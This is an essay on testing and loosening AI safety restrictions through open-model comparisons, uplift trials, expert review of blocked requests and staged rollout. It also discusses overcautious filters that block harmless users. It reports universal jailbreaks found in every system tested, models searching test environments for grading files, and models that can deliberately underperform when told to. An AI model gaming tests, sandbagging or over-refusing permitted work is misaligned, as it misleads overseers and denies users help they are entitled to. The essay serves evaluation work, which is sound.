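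The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested 13 open models, including the open-weight model Beam, on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the expert biologists' reference score of 31%. Beam scored highest, but four other models were within about a percentage point of it. Filtering this knowledge out of Beam alone would therefore have done little to stop an attacker, who could have downloaded one of the others.

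Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In 2025, UK AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a company that finds in January that no open model can match its own should check again by summer.

A weaker model may also match a stronger one on every separate question but fail to guide someone through a whole project, or make mistakes that only an expert would notice. Companies can reason in a circle. If five closed models all offer the same dangerous help, each company can say that restricting its own model would prevent nothing because the other four would still offer it, although restricting all five could prevent a great deal. The fairest comparison is with sources that nobody can withdraw, such as textbooks and open models that people have already downloaded.

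The company should also test whether its restriction stops people who try to bypass it. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Finding one took an expert ten minutes with a publicly known method on one system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. If attackers can get past a filter in ten minutes, it prevents little harm while still blocking honest users who don't try to bypass it.

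### Trials with people

Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether people can use a model's answers. They randomly give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

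*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Those in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

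*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) instead gave novices biology questions and coding tasks to do on a computer. The table shows how often participants succeeded in each trial.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer: all tests together | About 5% | Over 17% |
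| Computer: questions on virology methods | 5.1% | 27.7% |

In the computer trial, AI reportedly made novices 4.16 times more accurate. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, or about 3.4 times, but the improvement is large either way. UK AISI also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A company therefore can't use a laboratory trial to justify lifting a restriction on designing DNA sequences, for example.

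The laboratory result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Only nine people finished the three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

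*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of them lacked manual skill. The notebooks show that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method, so 41% of those who could have succeeded did, compared with 21% by the original count. Wrong advice from the models explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a trial that found little uplift in 2025 is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

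Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people, half of them with AI, to carry out simulated cyberattacks (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The effects were mostly too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical experience. But half of the AI users had requests refused, and 40% of those users had to follow up three or more times.

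The cyber trial therefore measured how much restricted models help people beyond what they can do with the internet alone. If the models add little, the restrictions may be unnecessary, or they may be blocking help the models would otherwise give. To tell which, researchers need to compare three groups: one with only the internet, one with the restricted model, and one with the same model unrestricted. The difference in results between the last two groups shows how much the restriction prevents.

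Trials like these are too slow for most decisions. METR's post puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and says a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The post suggests running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using quicker tests in between. It also advises companies to think in advance about which results should trigger new safeguards. The same advice applies to removing safeguards. For example, a company could promise to lift a restriction if the top of the plausible range is below 1.5. The laboratory trial would not have met that condition, because the top of its range was 2.62.

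A trial also measures success at tasks, not the number of attacks, so someone has to convert one into the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That is informed guesswork, but it is better than assuming the danger rises as much as the uplift.

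### What experts find among blocked requests

To test an everyday restriction, a company can draw a random sample of blocked requests from its records and ask experts to mark each as harmless or harmful. Complaints are a poor substitute because they leave out users who were blocked but didn't complain.

Suppose experts review 400 blocked requests for exploits and mark 20 of them as harmful. The true share of harmful requests is probably between 3% and 8%. With a threshold of 1%, the filter is justified overall, but it may still be far too strict for one kind of request, so the company should sample each kind separately.

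*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% of those from a much harder one. If 99 out of 100 chemistry questions were of the easier kind, the average would be under 2%, and a company looking only at that figure would not notice that it was blocking a quarter of specialists' questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while resisting attacks equally well, so a better filter may solve the problem without loosening the rule.

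Experts should look at a sample of allowed requests too, or the company will learn nothing about false negatives. These are rare, so it makes sense to take more of the sample from requests that only just passed.

The main weakness of this test is that reviewers can't see users' intentions. The programmer and the thief may send exactly the same request, and Anthropic points out that well-resourced attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The sample also leaves out everyone who has given up asking. A virologist who switched to another company's model in June would not appear in a sample from August, so the company would underestimate how much its filter hinders users.

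### Running a looser filter silently

Before loosening a filter, a company can run the looser version alongside the live one. The live filter still controls what users get, and the company records every request on which the two give different results. In the exploit example, there would be 997 such requests a day, and experts could concentrate on those. The company pays only for the extra computing and the experts' time.

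*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a silent run for a new monitor that looked for suspicious repetition in an AI system's output. On its first day, the monitor wrongly flagged a star rating shared by about ten sources. In live use, it would have repeated the mistake every day. The developers fixed it within hours and ran the monitor silently for 26 more days, during which it flagged nothing. Although they were adding a check, a silent run can also catch mistakes in removing one.

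A silent run of a looser filter can't show what users would do with the answers it would allow. Attackers also have no reason to change their behaviour while the old filter is still in force, so the looser filter may look safer in a silent run than it would be in use.

### Staged loosening and the rule of three

The company can then give the looser filter to a random 1% of accounts, then 10%, then everyone. It should randomize by account rather than by request, because otherwise a user who is refused can keep asking until the looser filter applies.

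Before the first stage, the company should write down what would make it restore the old filter. For exploits, it might do so if experts judge more than 1% of the newly answered requests harmful, or if one of the answers contributes to a serious attack. The accounts still under the old filter serve as a comparison group. Some small firms will suffer break-ins in any month regardless of what a chatbot answers, and without a comparison group the company may get the blame for all of them.

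A quiet trial proves less than people tend to think. Suppose that a fraction r of cases lead to harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If n cases have passed without harm, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 clean cases, the rate could still be almost one in 10,000. The repetition monitor's 26 quiet days are compatible with a false alarm about every nine days.

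Together with the decision rule, this determines how large a trial a company needs. When H is much larger than C, the threshold is about C/H, so the company needs about 3H/C clean cases to show that the share of harmful requests is below that threshold. The table assumes that blocking a harmless request costs the user $20.

| Average damage from answering a harmful request | Threshold for blocking | Clean cases needed |
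|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 500 million | 1.5 billion |

Experts can review 300 requests in a few days, but nobody can review 1.5 billion. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every harmful request. If they miss nine out of ten, the company has to review ten times as many requests. Trial loosening therefore suits harms that are fairly frequent and limited in size. For rare disasters, companies have to rely on comparisons with other sources and uplift trials, which measure a step towards a disaster and so don't require one to happen.

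### Making someone act on the results

Even good tests won't change a restriction if nobody has to act on the results, so a company should set an exit criterion and an expiry date when it adopts each restriction, before anyone knows the results. As with sunset clauses in law, the expiry date works only if renewal isn't a formality. Letting a restriction on biological weapons lapse entirely through an oversight would be reckless, but a broad restriction could default to a narrower one when it expires. For instance, a block on all of virology could shrink to a block on a short list of dangerous methods.

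Someone other than its author should review the restriction, with access to the blocked requests and permission to publish the conclusions.

The company should publish both error rates, which China already makes companies test before launch. *BioFirewall* (2026) shows why one is not enough. It reports how often three Claude models refused to deal with genetic or protein sequences, some of them for toxins and some harmless:

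| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8. It looks slightly safer on toxins alone, though that difference may be due to chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also gives both figures for Beam, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

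Trusted access helps the people who lose most from a restriction. Anthropic has verification programmes, and OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced a plan in October 2026 to offer eligible academic laboratories sponsored access to its life sciences model. Verified users also show the company which requests a looser filter would have to handle. But these users are often the most knowledgeable critics of the public filter, and they have less reason to complain about it once they have their own access.

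Finally, several people should share responsibility for loosening a restriction, so that no manager has to take the blame alone. Those who renew a restriction should also sign their decision, so that they have to defend keeping it. Shared responsibility can make people careless, because each may assume that another has checked the evidence. One way to prevent this is to make each person responsible for a particular question, such as whether the estimate of harm is sound.

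### A record for questions about medication doses

A company could put all this on one page. The record below is for an imaginary restriction on a chatbot, and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the restriction blocks | Questions about the maximum dose of 40 medicines that are dangerous in overdose |
| What users get instead | General safety advice, and a referral to the package leaflet, a pharmacist or emergency services |
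| Who loses help | Patients, parents and carers with ordinary questions |
| Estimates | C is $15. H is $3,000, from a 1 in 3,000 chance of an additional serious poisoning, valued at $9 million. The threshold is 0.5%. |
| Error rates at adoption | The classifier blocks 6% of harmless dose questions and misses 8% of harmful ones |
| Trusted access | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists, after a check of their licence |
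| Exit criterion | Exempt any type of question for which experts find at most four harmful requests in a random sample of 2,000 blocked ones. Lift the whole restriction if pharmacists, comparing answers blind, find that the chatbot's add no danger beyond the package leaflet. |
| How to loosen | Four weeks of silent running, then 1%, 10% and 100% of accounts |
| When to reverse | More than 0.5% of newly answered questions are harmful, or an answer contributes to a serious poisoning |
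| Adopted and expires | February 1, 2027, and February 1, 2028, unless the people below renew it in public with new figures |
| Responsible people | Author: head of safety policy. Reviewer: a hospital pharmacist from outside the company. Both sign any decision to loosen or renew, together with the head of product. |
| Publication | Both error rates and the number of blocked questions, every three months |
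| Separate rule | Extra protections in conversations with signs of self-harm stay in force whatever happens to this restriction |

The exit criterion allows at most four harmful requests in a sample of 2,000, or 0.2%, although the threshold is 0.5%, because a sample can understate the true share. Four is the highest count at which the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below the threshold.

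The least certain figure is the 1 in 3,000 chance of an additional poisoning. If a toxicologist argued convincingly for 1 in 300, H would be $30,000 and the threshold 0.05%. A sample with no harmful requests would then have to contain about 6,000 questions. The toxicologist can challenge the estimate because it is stated, which is much harder when the company says only that it is being careful.

### Attackers who wait, routine reviews and easy targets

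A patient attacker could behave well during a trial and misuse the looser filter once it applies to everyone. The company can make this harder by hiring people to attack the filter during the trial and by continuing to sample requests afterwards. These measures can't rule out misuse, so the company shouldn't rely on a trial at all where one successful attack would be a disaster. An attacker who wants to exploit old, public flaws has little reason to wait months for a looser filter, because he could use another tool today.

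Reviews can also become routine, as some sunset reviews have. A company with 200 restrictions would have to review about four a week to cover them all each year, and reviewers would soon be copying last year's conclusions. It would do better to concentrate on the few restrictions that block the most requests, and to review a restriction early when something relevant happens, such as the release of an open model that gives the same help. It can also add requests with known answers to the samples to check whether reviewers are still reading carefully.

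Any published target encourages cheating. Companies could meet China's cap on refusals, for example, by writing easy questions. Models can also distort results. In a test of DNA design, Beam and another open model, Inkling 1T, searched the test environment for files that might reveal how the grading worked, but found nothing useful. UK AISI found that some models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but in its tests of models released up to October 2025, it saw no evidence that they did so unprompted. A model that hid its abilities this way would make a necessary restriction look pointless.

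Secret tests by outsiders would help here, as they would with the EU's nudification ban. The testers could also compare the results with a random sample of real users' requests, which neither the company nor the model can determine in advance.
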